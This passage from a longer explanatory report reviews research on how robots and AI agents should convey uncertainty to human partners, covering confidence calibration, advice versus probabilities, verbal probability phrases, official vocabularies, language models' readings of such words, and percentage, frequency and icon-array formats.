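The 2018 result also implies that the robot's confidence figures were badly calibrated. If a robot names the likelier state and its confidence is calibrated, even its least confident verdicts are right at least half the time, so a partner with no other evidence cannot beat its accuracy by overruling it. The students did beat it, by 85.1% to 80%, so more of the verdicts they overruled must have been wrong than right. The robot apparently overestimated its camera's accuracy, but its confidence was still useful because it dropped when the robot was more likely to be wrong.

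If the robot had instead attached 80% to every verdict, the figure would have been calibrated, but it would not have helped its partner find the three mistakes, just as a base rate announced at every door would not. The partner could have done no better than follow every verdict and be right 80% of the time. The robot with a degraded sensor in the earlier example is more dangerous, because its unjustified confidence in each all-clear would only reassure its partner.

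In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) showed 110 people three-second animations of falling dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. In each of 100 trials, people answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Li and Steyvers varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

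| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People ended up about as accurate as the AI when its confidence was uninformative, and 12 points more accurate than the AI when its confidence was highly informative. They did just as well with an AI that was right only 55% of the time, provided its confidence was equally informative.

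Arithmetic shows why. Someone who knew exactly when the first AI was wrong would use its answer in the 66% of trials where it was right and their own in the other 34%. If they were right in 53% of those, their total would be 66% + 0.53 × 34%, or 84%. For the weaker AI, the same calculation with 57% gives 81%. Participants came fairly close to both limits.

This also helps explain a null result in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw a computer model's probability of rain or of a borrower repaying a loan, either raw or corrected for calibration. In the rain task, the raw figures were off by about nine percentage points on average and the corrected ones by less than one. The correction changed neither people's trust nor how closely their actions tracked the model's predictions. But the correction method can only stretch or compress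 the scale, so it never makes a day that looked riskier than another look safer. Somebody who reacts more strongly to higher numbers will behave much the same before and after.

Calibration still matters for hidden hazards despite their result. Participants in the rain task rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, with no stakes that would have made one answer right. But if a robot at the door of a building reports a 15% probability when the true figure is 24%, its partner will wrongly conclude that the risk is below the 22% threshold. An informative number is enough for a partner who uses it only to rank verdicts, but comparing it with a threshold also requires calibration.

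### Advice that people ignored

A scouting robot's "dangerous" is effectively a recommendation, because it has only one sensible response. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) separated recommendations from probabilities more cleanly, using a game about salting roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in full. University students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter days. Salting cost $1,000 a day. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the probability of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, which is not far from the threshold for wearing gear.

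All 284 players in the analysis saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw the probability of frost, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and a fourth group saw advice from a computer program. The program recommended salting whenever the probability was 17% or more, which was the best possible policy, but did not reveal the probability. LeClerc compared each group's average expected loss per day with the loss under the best policy. For players who had the more accurate forecasts in the first half of the game, the results were:

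| Message | Expected loss per day above the best policy | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

Both ways of stating the probability led to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone. The advice did not significantly improve decisions, although players who obeyed it would have had no excess loss. Among players who started with the less accurate forecasts, decisions did not differ significantly between the four messages, so the benefit of a number may depend on how accurate the first forecasts are.

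Even where seeing the probability of frost helped players overall, it made their decisions worse when the probability was between 17% and 23%. In that range, players who saw it salted less often than players who didn't, apparently because a 20% chance seemed too small to justify buying salt. Among the players who saw percentages, the few who reported a cutoff for salting put it at 31% on average. Of the 155 players who saw either kind of probability, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

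As in the scouting task, mistakes near the threshold do little harm. Leaving the roads unsalted costs an average of $200 more than salting them when the chance of frost is 20%, but $1,400 more when it is 40%. Players with probabilities came out ahead because they did better where errors cost a lot, though they did worse where errors cost little. In a task with a threshold of 1%, a cutoff of 31% would be dangerous, because a partner who saw a 20% chance of serious injury would go in unprotected.

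According to LeClerc, players followed the advice for only three days on average. The program recommended salting on 42 of the 60 days with the more accurate forecasts, and frost came on only 17 of those 42. When the threshold is low, even perfect advice to take precautions will usually look wrong the next morning. A player who has read "20%" at least knows beforehand that frost probably won't come.

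LeClerc then tried explaining the advice to new players. Some read how the 17% cutoff follows from the costs, and others read that following the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation improved trust or decisions. But the players still did not see the probability of frost each night, so even those who understood the cutoff could not check whether it had been reached.

In a third experiment, players who had both the advice and a probability did clearly better than players who had only the temperature. LeClerc concluded that the combination kept the benefits of each part, including less risk-taking at low probabilities, but the figures don't support the claim about risk-taking. Just above the threshold, players wrongly left the roads unsalted 60% of the time with advice and a percentage, 51% with advice and a number of days out of 100, and 55% with only the temperature. No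 group had a probability without advice, so the experiment can't show that adding advice to a probability helped.

The evidence is stronger for adding a probability to advice than for the reverse. In a later version of the game, with a $5,000 penalty and a 20% threshold, LeClerc gave advice to everyone except a control group and also told half of the advised players the probability. Among players whose advice followed the correct threshold, adding the probability cut the average expected loss from $1,050 to $991 a day, where the lowest possible loss was $920. Those told the probability also followed the advice more closely.

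LeClerc's payment scheme in the first three experiments may have encouraged players to gamble. Players earned a dollar for every $1,000 above a final balance of $24,000 and nothing below it, so a player who had fallen far behind had no more money to lose by skipping the salt. People facing real injuries would not have that limit on their losses.

### When displayed confidence makes no difference

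Other research on AI advice is less encouraging than the scouting experiments. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that an AI's prediction, confidence and stated accuracy strongly influence what people do, but that earlier work found no evidence that confidence scores make assisted predictions more accurate. Nizri and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which showing the AI's confidence brought people's trust closer to its performance but was not enough to improve joint decisions, partly because people need their own knowledge to make up for the AI's errors.

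Li and Steyvers show mathematically that in the extreme case, where a person can do no better than guess, the best policy is to accept every answer the AI gives, regardless of its confidence.

A hidden hazard is different because a partner who doubts the verdict "safe" can put on the gear, which protects them even if they know nothing about what is behind the door. A confidence figure can therefore help someone with no evidence of their own, but studies that score only right and wrong answers will not measure that benefit. The null results apply more directly when someone must choose between two diagnoses with no safe option.

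People also fail to use simpler figures. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 37.0% before they saw its answers and 49.8% afterwards, although they could have expected about 76% if they had accepted every answer. Explanations of the answers raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers to reject, and these participants evidently rejected far too many.

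In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the display did not show the AI's uncertainty, but their confidence had no significant association with how well they did the task. A designer who chose the display that made users most confident might therefore remove the uncertainty without any evidence that decisions would improve. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict, rather than giving no explanation, made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.

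*As Confidence Aligns* found that people's confidence in their own judgment moves towards the confidence an AI displays. Most participants began less confident than the AI, so the experiment mainly shows confidence rising. Such a shift could be harmful when the person has independent evidence. For example, a partner who has heard footsteps in the building may become more or less sure of what they heard because of a number that isn't based on the footsteps.

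### Forecasting and advising

If two people would lose different amounts by acting or not acting, they can use the same forecast of how likely something is but may need opposite advice about what to do. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) shows that the wording of a forecast can turn it into advice even when the speaker doesn't intend it.

In two studies, 258 and 601 people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a roughly corresponding percentage. Participants then learned that they had followed the forecast, buying the stock only if a rise was probable, and whether the price had gone up. When the adviser had given a low probability, "unlikely" damaged the adviser's credibility more than the percentage did if the stock rose, but earned more credibility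 if it fell. For high probabilities, words and numbers did equally well.

Collins and Mandel explain this by which outcome a phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely to rise" draws attention to the stock not rising and sounds like advice not to buy. "About a 20% chance of rising" mentions the same event but discourages buying less clearly, and some people may hear it as encouragement. In the second experiment, participants judged that the words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and the numbers did the reverse. Credibility depended heavily on whether the implied recommendation had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel controlled for that, the forecast's numerical accuracy had almost no relation to credibility.

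In the scouting task, a forecast can imply the wrong recommendation. If the robot estimates a 33% chance of gunmen and calls them "unlikely", the word is defensible as a forecast but sounds like permission to go in without gear. That is bad advice, because the gear is worth wearing when the chance is above 22%. Giving the percentage instead would not imply a recommendation either way. The robot could also give the right advice explicitly by saying that the building is probably safe but the gear is still worth wearing.

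The evidence comes from one imaginary scenario about a possible gain, with a human adviser and only two probability words. Collins and Mandel suggest that the effects might differ for losses or threats to life, and that people facing something like a tornado might prefer guidance on what to do. Even so, their proposal suits machines well. They want experts to give forecasts as numbers and to support any advice with explicit reasons, so that listeners can tell the forecast from the advice.

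LeClerc suspects that players ignored the salting program because its fixed cutoff did not match their tolerance for risk. This would be a poor reason within the game, where the costs were the same for everyone, but it is often a good one elsewhere. A robot that recommends entering unprotected has assumed how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid an injury, and its partner may disagree. If the robot also gives the probability, the partner can use it to make a decision without accepting that assumption.

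### Choosing the message

The right message depends on whether the agent knows the person's costs and whether its confidence is informative.

| Situation | What to send | Scouting example |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is far from any plausible threshold, or there is no time to weigh it | A recommended action | "Put your gear on." |
| The agent does not know what delay or injury costs this person | The probability of harm | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured if you go in without gear." |
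| The agent and the person agree on the costs | The probability, the threshold and a recommended action | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured without gear. Gear is worth wearing above 22%, so I recommend it." |
| The agent's confidence does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones | The verdict and its predictive value | "I found no danger. About 97 of 100 such reports are correct." |

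A verdict alone is hard to justify when the agent has an informative probability and the person has time to hear it. In both scouting experiments, adding a confidence figure to an imperfect robot's verdict greatly improved decisions, and designers can't count on a robot being faultless. If the agent does give a verdict, "probably safe, but wear the gear" is better than "safe" when the hazard is probably absent but wearing the gear is still the better choice.

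When the costs are known, a number should usually come with a recommendation, because people who see only the number tend to set their threshold for acting too high. This is an inference from players who ignored a 20% chance of frost, as LeClerc never compared a number alone with a number plus advice. That stating the threshold would also help is a further guess, because nobody in LeClerc's experiments received the probability, the advice and the threshold together. One experiment gave players the threshold without the probability, and another gave them the probability and the advice without the threshold.

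## Words or numbers

An agent can express a probability in words instead of numbers. The robot outside the doctor's office could call an injury "unlikely" or "possible" instead of giving it a 33% chance. Psychologists call such expressions verbal probabilities. People use them more readily than percentages, and AI assistants usually hedge with them too. In the scouting task, a word works only if the partner takes it to mean a probability on the same side of the 22% threshold as the robot's estimate.

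### What people take a phrase to mean

To find out what a phrase conveys, researchers ask people to turn it into numbers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. According to one, the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's writers had in mind. Then 809 of them did the same for phrases on their own.

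On average, people took "unlikely" to mean 29% in a sentence and 22% on its own, and "likely" to mean 73% and 75%. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation in the best estimates of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". These figures include participants who could see an official range next to the phrase, so the spread is probably wider among people who see only the word.

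On average, people take "unlikely" to mean almost exactly the probability at which protective gear becomes worth wearing. Somebody one standard deviation below the average takes the word in a sentence to mean about 8%. So if the robot says "unlikely", some partners will put the gear on and others won't, even if they all believe the robot.

Wintle and colleagues offer two possible reasons why negative phrases vary more. One is that "unlikely" directs attention to an event not happening, without naming what will happen instead. The other is that people pay more attention to events that happen than to those that don't, so they get less practice at judging how often unlikely events happen. Verbal warnings about improbable hazards have to use the phrases that people interpret least consistently.

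In a more detailed method, each person rates how well a series of percentages fits a phrase, on a scale from "absolutely not" to "absolutely". The ratings form a curve called a membership function. The curve peaks at the percentage that fits best, and a wider curve means the phrase is vaguer to that person. The method can therefore separate one person's vagueness from disagreement between people.

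### Severity

Readings of a probability phrase differ from person to person, and the average reading also changes with the event, so a designer can't plan around a single average. In an experiment by Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, people imagined a doctor telling them that they had, for example, a "slight chance" of warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer, and said what probability they thought the doctor had in mind. According to Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people at first gave lower figures for more serious conditions, apparently because they assumed that serious illnesses are rarer. After learning that the conditions were equally common, they gave higher figures as severity increased, but lower ones again for life-threatening conditions.

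Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, suggest that politeness explains why people read the same word as a higher probability when the condition is more serious. They asked 810 people in France to imagine a family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia or from deafness, two conditions with about the same prevalence. On average, participants took the word to mean a 59% chance of insomnia and a 67% chance of deafness. Sixty per cent thought the doctor said "possibly" about deafness to break the news gently, against 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 who thought the doctor was simply unsure in both cases, the two average probabilities were nearly equal, at 57% and 56%.

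The politeness question came last, so some people who already thought deafness was likely may have picked "tactful" to justify their estimate. It is also unclear whether anyone would think a scouting robot was being tactful. People seem more likely to think that of a chatbot with a considerate manner.

Patt and Schrag found a shift in the other direction. Half of their 152 students played weather forecasters who had to describe a 10% chance of either a devastating hurricane or a few snow flurries in Boston. They chose stronger words for the hurricane. The other half played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their most common estimate was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate the probability of severe events and that listeners correct for it. If a machine uses the same word for 10% whatever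 the event, listeners who make this correction will underestimate the danger. The viewers may also have given lower estimates for the hurricane because they thought hurricanes were rarer than snow, which the experiment did not control for.

A hazard's severity already affects the decision by lowering the threshold, so a partner who also lets severity affect their reading of the word counts it twice. Reading the word too high wastes at most 40 seconds on needless gear, but reading it too low is far worse. If the robot says "a slight chance" and means 5%, a partner whose threshold is 1% will still make the right choice if they take it to mean 15%, but not if they take it to mean 0.5%. Weber and Hilton's life-threatening illnesses and the Boston hurricane both suggest that people can read a word as a lower probability in the cases where doing so is most dangerous.

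### Base rates and direction

People also interpret a phrase according to how common they think the event is. Patt and Schrag report that a "slight chance" of rain means a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found strong effects of this kind for words such as "possible" and "usually" (*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*). In one of their two experiments, professional weather forecasters judged medical statements.

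An agent that has applied Bayes' rule has already included the base rate in its estimate. A partner who hears "a slight chance of gunmen" and takes it to mean a higher probability at a barracks than at a bakery counts the base rate a second time.

Numbers don't remove this effect completely. In an experiment from Windschitl and Weber's *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?* (1999), people read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. They tended to call this "somewhat unlikely" if the destination was Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if it was Honolulu. Later, those who had read about Calcutta remembered a higher percentage. Still, someone who has just heard "30%" can compare it with a threshold regardless of how likely it feels, which they couldn't do with "somewhat unlikely".

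Phrases also have a direction. "A small chance" points towards the event happening and "unlikely" points towards it not happening, though both may stand for the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given both phrases the same number. Direction can therefore change what people do without changing the probability they would state, perhaps because people hear recommendations in such words, as Collins and Mandel found.

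Prike, Bijak and colleagues (2021), in *How Safe is this Trip?*, told 1,006 Americans that it was "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that they could travel safely during a pandemic or on a migrant boat. People responded to whether the phrase was positive or negative, but did not distinguish "likely" from "very likely" or "unlikely" from "very unlikely". They also tended to think travel would be safe even after hearing that safety was unlikely. If partners treat a robot's phrases in the same way, they will not respond when it downgrades a threat from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", even though the probability might have fallen from 33% to 3%.

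### Two agents, one hazard

If two robots scan the same building and both report to the partner, the partner has to combine their reports. Across eight studies with 7,334 participants, *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) found that people usually average numerical forecasts but are more likely to treat verbal ones as adding up. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) gives examples from this work. When two advisers each put the chance that a stock would rise at 60–69%, most people settled on 60–69%. When both called a rise "rather likely", many concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people towards "quite unlikely".

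Averaging two robots' warnings understates the danger if their sensors' errors are independent, and treating the warnings as cumulative overstates it if both robots use the same camera feed.

Words are worse at low probabilities. Suppose two robots with independent sensors each put the probability of gunmen at 33% and report "unlikely". Since the base rate is 20%, each robot has found some evidence of danger, because its readings were twice as likely to come from a dangerous building as from a safe one. Together, the two sets of readings multiply the odds of danger by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. Averaging the numbers gives 33%, which is too low but still above the threshold for wearing gear. A partner who hears "unlikely" twice and concludes "very unlikely" has lowered the estimate when it should have gone up, and may well go in unprotected.

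Teigen and colleagues attribute the direction of the shift to the direction of the phrase, not to whether the probability is high or low. If they are right, two reports of "a small chance" should make a partner more worried and two reports of "unlikely" should make the partner less worried, even if both phrases mean 33%.

It is still unclear why people treat words as cumulative. Gaertig's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that the researchers tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any single one. Strueder and Windschitl (2024) reproduced the difference between words and numbers, but also found that people consider whether advisers are independent in both formats. The safest arrangement is for the robots to pool their readings and send one number. If they must report separately, they should say whether they share a sensor, so that people can judge whether the reports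 are independent.

### Official vocabularies

Intelligence agencies ran into the problem of vague words early. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, took "serious possibility" in an estimate to mean about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues responsible for such estimates what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

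One remedy is to give each phrase a fixed range. Prike and colleagues set two such vocabularies side by side, one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the other from the US intelligence community:

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% |
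| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest phrase | Under 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and about even on the IPCC's. Neither scale has a boundary at 22%, the threshold for wearing gear in the scouting robot example. The IPCC's "unlikely" therefore covers both buildings that call for gear and buildings that don't. Nearly all of the American "unlikely" range calls for gear, though the word suggests otherwise. For the partner with a 1% threshold, even "almost no chance" means gear is worth wearing.

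A fixed range also helps only if the reader sees it. Wintle and colleagues divided their participants into four groups. One saw the phrase alone, one had a link to the American table, one could hover over the phrase to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The researchers compared the range each person gave for the phrase with the official one. If a person gives 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

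| Format | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of people with the link opened the table, and 46% of those who could hover said they had. Printing the ranges in brackets worked because nobody had to look anything up. Even so, almost one in five best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. More numerate participants gave estimates closer to the official ranges.

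Wintle and colleagues note that Budescu and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit with IPCC sentences, although the overlap was lower, rising from 18.5% to 33.6% with brackets. The IPCC's scale is harder to follow, because "likely" means anything from 66% upwards and so includes "very likely". Other research suggests that people read a range more accurately when it gives both ends, such as "0–33%", than when it says "under 33%".

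All these experiments measured whether readers understood a word as the institution had defined it, not whether they made better decisions. A range in brackets also gives the definition of the word rather than the estimate for the particular case. If the robot's estimate is 33%, saying "unlikely (20–45%)" leaves out the more precise figure, and a partner may think the robot is unsure where in that range the probability lies.

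### The weather record

Weather forecasters choose between words and numbers every day, and the research on their warnings is the largest body of evidence available. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), written for the US weather agency, reviews 327 studies of how people respond to probability information, some of them from medicine and other fields. It recommends that forecasters always put a number in or next to a verbal probability. For example, "possible" in "Severe thunderstorms are possible this evening" becomes "possible (20% to 30% chance)". Where understanding matters most, it advises giving the number first or alone.

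If no number is available, Ripberger and colleagues recommend a graded adjective, as in "a low chance", over a bare "there is a chance". They warn against "possible" because people interpret it so differently. People often reserve "improbable" for things that have never happened and take it to mean about 1%, when a forecaster may mean 10% or 20%. A "moderate" risk also worries people more if it was previously called "low" than if it was called "high", so a robot that revises its words between scans may convey an unintended trend.

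The review also rates the quality of its evidence. Studies of whether people understand and use probabilities scored high, while studies of words generally scored low, particularly those on severity and direction. The evidence for adding a number is therefore stronger than the evidence for how far a given word will mislead. In the French experiment, severity raised the probability people read into a word by eight points, but the effect may differ for hazards such as gas or gunmen, so a designer who chose a milder word to compensate would be guessing.

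### When a language model picks the word

Many agents now use a language model to write their messages, so how the model interprets a word matters as well as how the reader does. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", ten times per phrase. The models included several versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 as well as small open models. The researchers compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

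The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher values than people for the other phrases. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The average human values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and the models' values add up to about 96%, so the models put each word about five points higher on average. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are 84% for people and 91% for the models. The excess may be about two points larger for negative phrases, but Petridis and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

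If a model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than its reader does, the reader will underestimate the hazard. Petridis and colleagues give the example of a safety system that reports a fault as "improbable" and leaves its operator too confident. The size of the gap depends on which people the models are compared with. In Wintle and colleagues' more recent sample, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" on their own add up to 97, about the same as the models', so the models show no general upward shift for this pair relative to those readers. Differences between readers are also several times larger than a five-point gap.

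A model may also use words inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were within 6. Four small models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than the 25-point error they would get by always answering 50. A robot that runs a small model on its own hardware could have a good estimate and still choose a word that misstates it.

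Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them more consistent, but no closer to people's. Occasionally it made them worse, as when GPT-5.4 nano once concluded after reasoning that "impossible" meant a 90% chance.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the values people give to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They used these values to score the hedges that two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, attached to answers in mathematics, science and medicine. The human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. The models tended to use "possible" to express less uncertainty than people do, which agrees with the 51% that Petridis and colleagues found. Duan and colleagues then fitted separate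 values to each model's successes and failures, and these predicted its errors better than the human values did.

Such a table helps a machine to interpret a model's words, but people at a door won't have memorized one. Problems can also arise when a model has to interpret the words. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they already treat the statement it qualifies as true, and that this effect is much stronger in models than in people. A coding assistant that reads a colleague's note that a folder is "probably" unused may therefore give the note more or less weight depending on whether it already treated the folder as unused. A simple precaution is to have the model or sensor program supply a number and have ordinary code look up any word that accompanies it. This fixes the word's meaning on the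 machine's side, but the number still has to be calibrated.

### The case for words

Words have advantages over numbers. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, note that speakers prefer words and find them easier and more natural. Words also don't suggest precision that the speaker lacks. Patt and Schrag add that experts who cannot agree on a figure may still agree on "unlikely", and may otherwise have to leave a dangerous possibility out of the report. They also argue that a percentage makes less sense to many people when the event can happen only once and has no past record.

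But it is mainly speakers who prefer words. According to a review by Teigen (2022), listeners tend to prefer numbers, though less so when the probability is imprecise. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, found that people more often used words for uncertainty that came from their own lack of knowledge and numbers for uncertainty about frequencies. This difference shrank greatly when both kinds of uncertainty were equally precise. People often seem to choose words because their estimates are rough.

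An agent can use numbers to show how rough an estimate is, either by rounding ("about a third") or by giving a range for the specific case ("between 25% and 40%"). The word "unlikely" doesn't give the listener this information. The range can also reflect disagreement between two sensor models. The experiments in *When unlikely outcomes occur* agree with Collins and Mandel that speakers lose less credibility after an improbable event if they gave a number instead of a word.

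Resistance to numbers can fade with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where, from 2004 to 2011, an analyst named Barnes promoted adding a figure to every verbal probability, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Members objected at first that figures would look like scientific measurements. They got used to the figures, and Barnes reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments.

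### Pairing a word with a number

The evidence supports giving the probability as a number before any descriptive phrase. A phrase that follows should match the action, pointing towards harm when the probability is above the person's threshold for acting and away from harm only when it is below. An agent that doesn't know the threshold should give the number alone. The advice about direction is an inference from the studies of treatments and travel, because none of them tested a number paired with a phrase on people facing a hidden hazard.

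A robot that estimates a 33% chance of injury at the doctor's office might report, "It is unlikely that you will be injured in the doctor's office." The word roughly fits both official vocabularies, and many partners would go in without gear after hearing it. Adding the official American range gives "unlikely (20–45%)", which is clearer but still sounds like permission. The robot's own figure is more informative than the range, and replacing "unlikely" with "serious risk" removes the false reassurance: "There is about a 33% chance that you will be injured in the doctor's office if you go in without gear. That is a serious risk." If a second robot has reached the same figure from the same camera feed, the message needs one more sentence: "Both robots used the same camera, so count this as one report."

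## Percentages, frequencies and pictures

After a silent scan, the example robot puts the probability of danger at 2.7%, or about 3%. Its designers can show that number to the partner in several forms:

| Form | What the partner sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 3% |
| Rate | 3 in 100 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 33 |
| Full icon array | 100 symbols, 3 of them filled |
| Affected-only icon array | 3 filled symbols and nothing else |
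| Bar | A bar with 3% of its length filled |
| Pie chart | A circle with a slice of 11 degrees |
| Ten dots | Ten empty dots, because 3% rounds to none |

The two icon arrays look like this:

```
Full:           ●●●○○○○○○○ ○○○○○○○○○○
                ○○○○○○○○○○ ○○○○○○○○○○
                ○○○○○○○○○○ ○○○○○○○○○○
                ○○○○○○○○○○ ○○○○○○○○○○
                ○○○○○○○○○○ ○○○○○○○○○○

Affected only:  ●●●
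```

Three symbols mean little unless a caption gives the total, and ten dots cannot show 3%. The other forms give the same probability, but people don't always respond to them the same way.

### How reviewers grade the evidence

Most experiments that compare these forms come from medicine. The Making Numbers Meaningful project found 316 articles, published up to 2020, that tested ways of giving health probabilities to patients and other lay people. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews 218 findings on whether people understand a single probability. *Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews 466 findings on how large a risk feels, what people do about it, whether they trust the information and which form they like.

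A finding here is one comparison of two forms on one outcome. Expert reviewers scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10 and set aside those scoring 4 or less. They call evidence strong if at least two findings agree closely and at least one of them scored 7 or more. Evidence is moderate if the findings agree but are less credible, or if credible findings show an effect but others show none. A single highly credible finding counts as weak evidence. Evidence is insufficient if findings point in opposite directions, however many there are.

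A "strong" grade therefore means that an effect probably exists, but it may be small. The reviewers also grade some findings of no difference as "strong", and that grade is less reassuring when the studies were small.

### Reading and using the number

No numerical form is consistently the easiest to find on a page or to remember. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues review, people found percentages in a table about a drug more easily than rates per 1,000. Of two others, one slightly favoured rates and the other percentages. The evidence on arithmetic is also mixed. Three findings favour percentages over the other forms, five show no difference, and one favours rates.

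Strong evidence shows that people calculate more accurately when all the rates they see have the same denominator. In the "1 in X" format, the denominator changes with every probability, and a larger number means a smaller risk. Two highly credible findings show that people are better at picking the larger of two risks from rates with a common denominator than from "1 in X", though two other findings show no difference. The format is also awkward for the scouting task, where the 22% threshold for wearing gear becomes "1 in 4.5" and the 69% chance of danger after a warning becomes "1 in 1.4".

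In a large study by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered whole percentages best, and trust was highest with no more than one decimal place. Extra digits also made the risk seem larger, so a robot that reports "2.703%" may sound less believable and more alarming than one that reports "3%".

Moderate evidence shows that people calculate better with a picture and a number together than with either alone. Icons that show only those affected are an exception. Adding them to a rate made people worse at answering questions about the probability, though this evidence is weak. People remember an array of human figures better than an array of blocks, and they compare two arrays more easily if the filled symbols are grouped instead of scattered.

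### How large the risk feels

"1 in 33" tends to feel like a bigger risk than "3%" or "3 in 100". Ancker and colleagues count 22 findings on this effect, 16 of which show it, and rate the evidence strong. In some experiments, the effect appeared only at certain probabilities and in certain emotional conditions.

There is also strong evidence that percentages and rates feel about equally large. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports a consistent result from an experiment in which people learned how likely a cream was to make them itch. Those who read a negatively worded frequency put the probability of itching at 38% on average, against 30% for those who read the equivalent percentage, but the difference was not significant. Both forms also helped the players of LeClerc's road-salting game.

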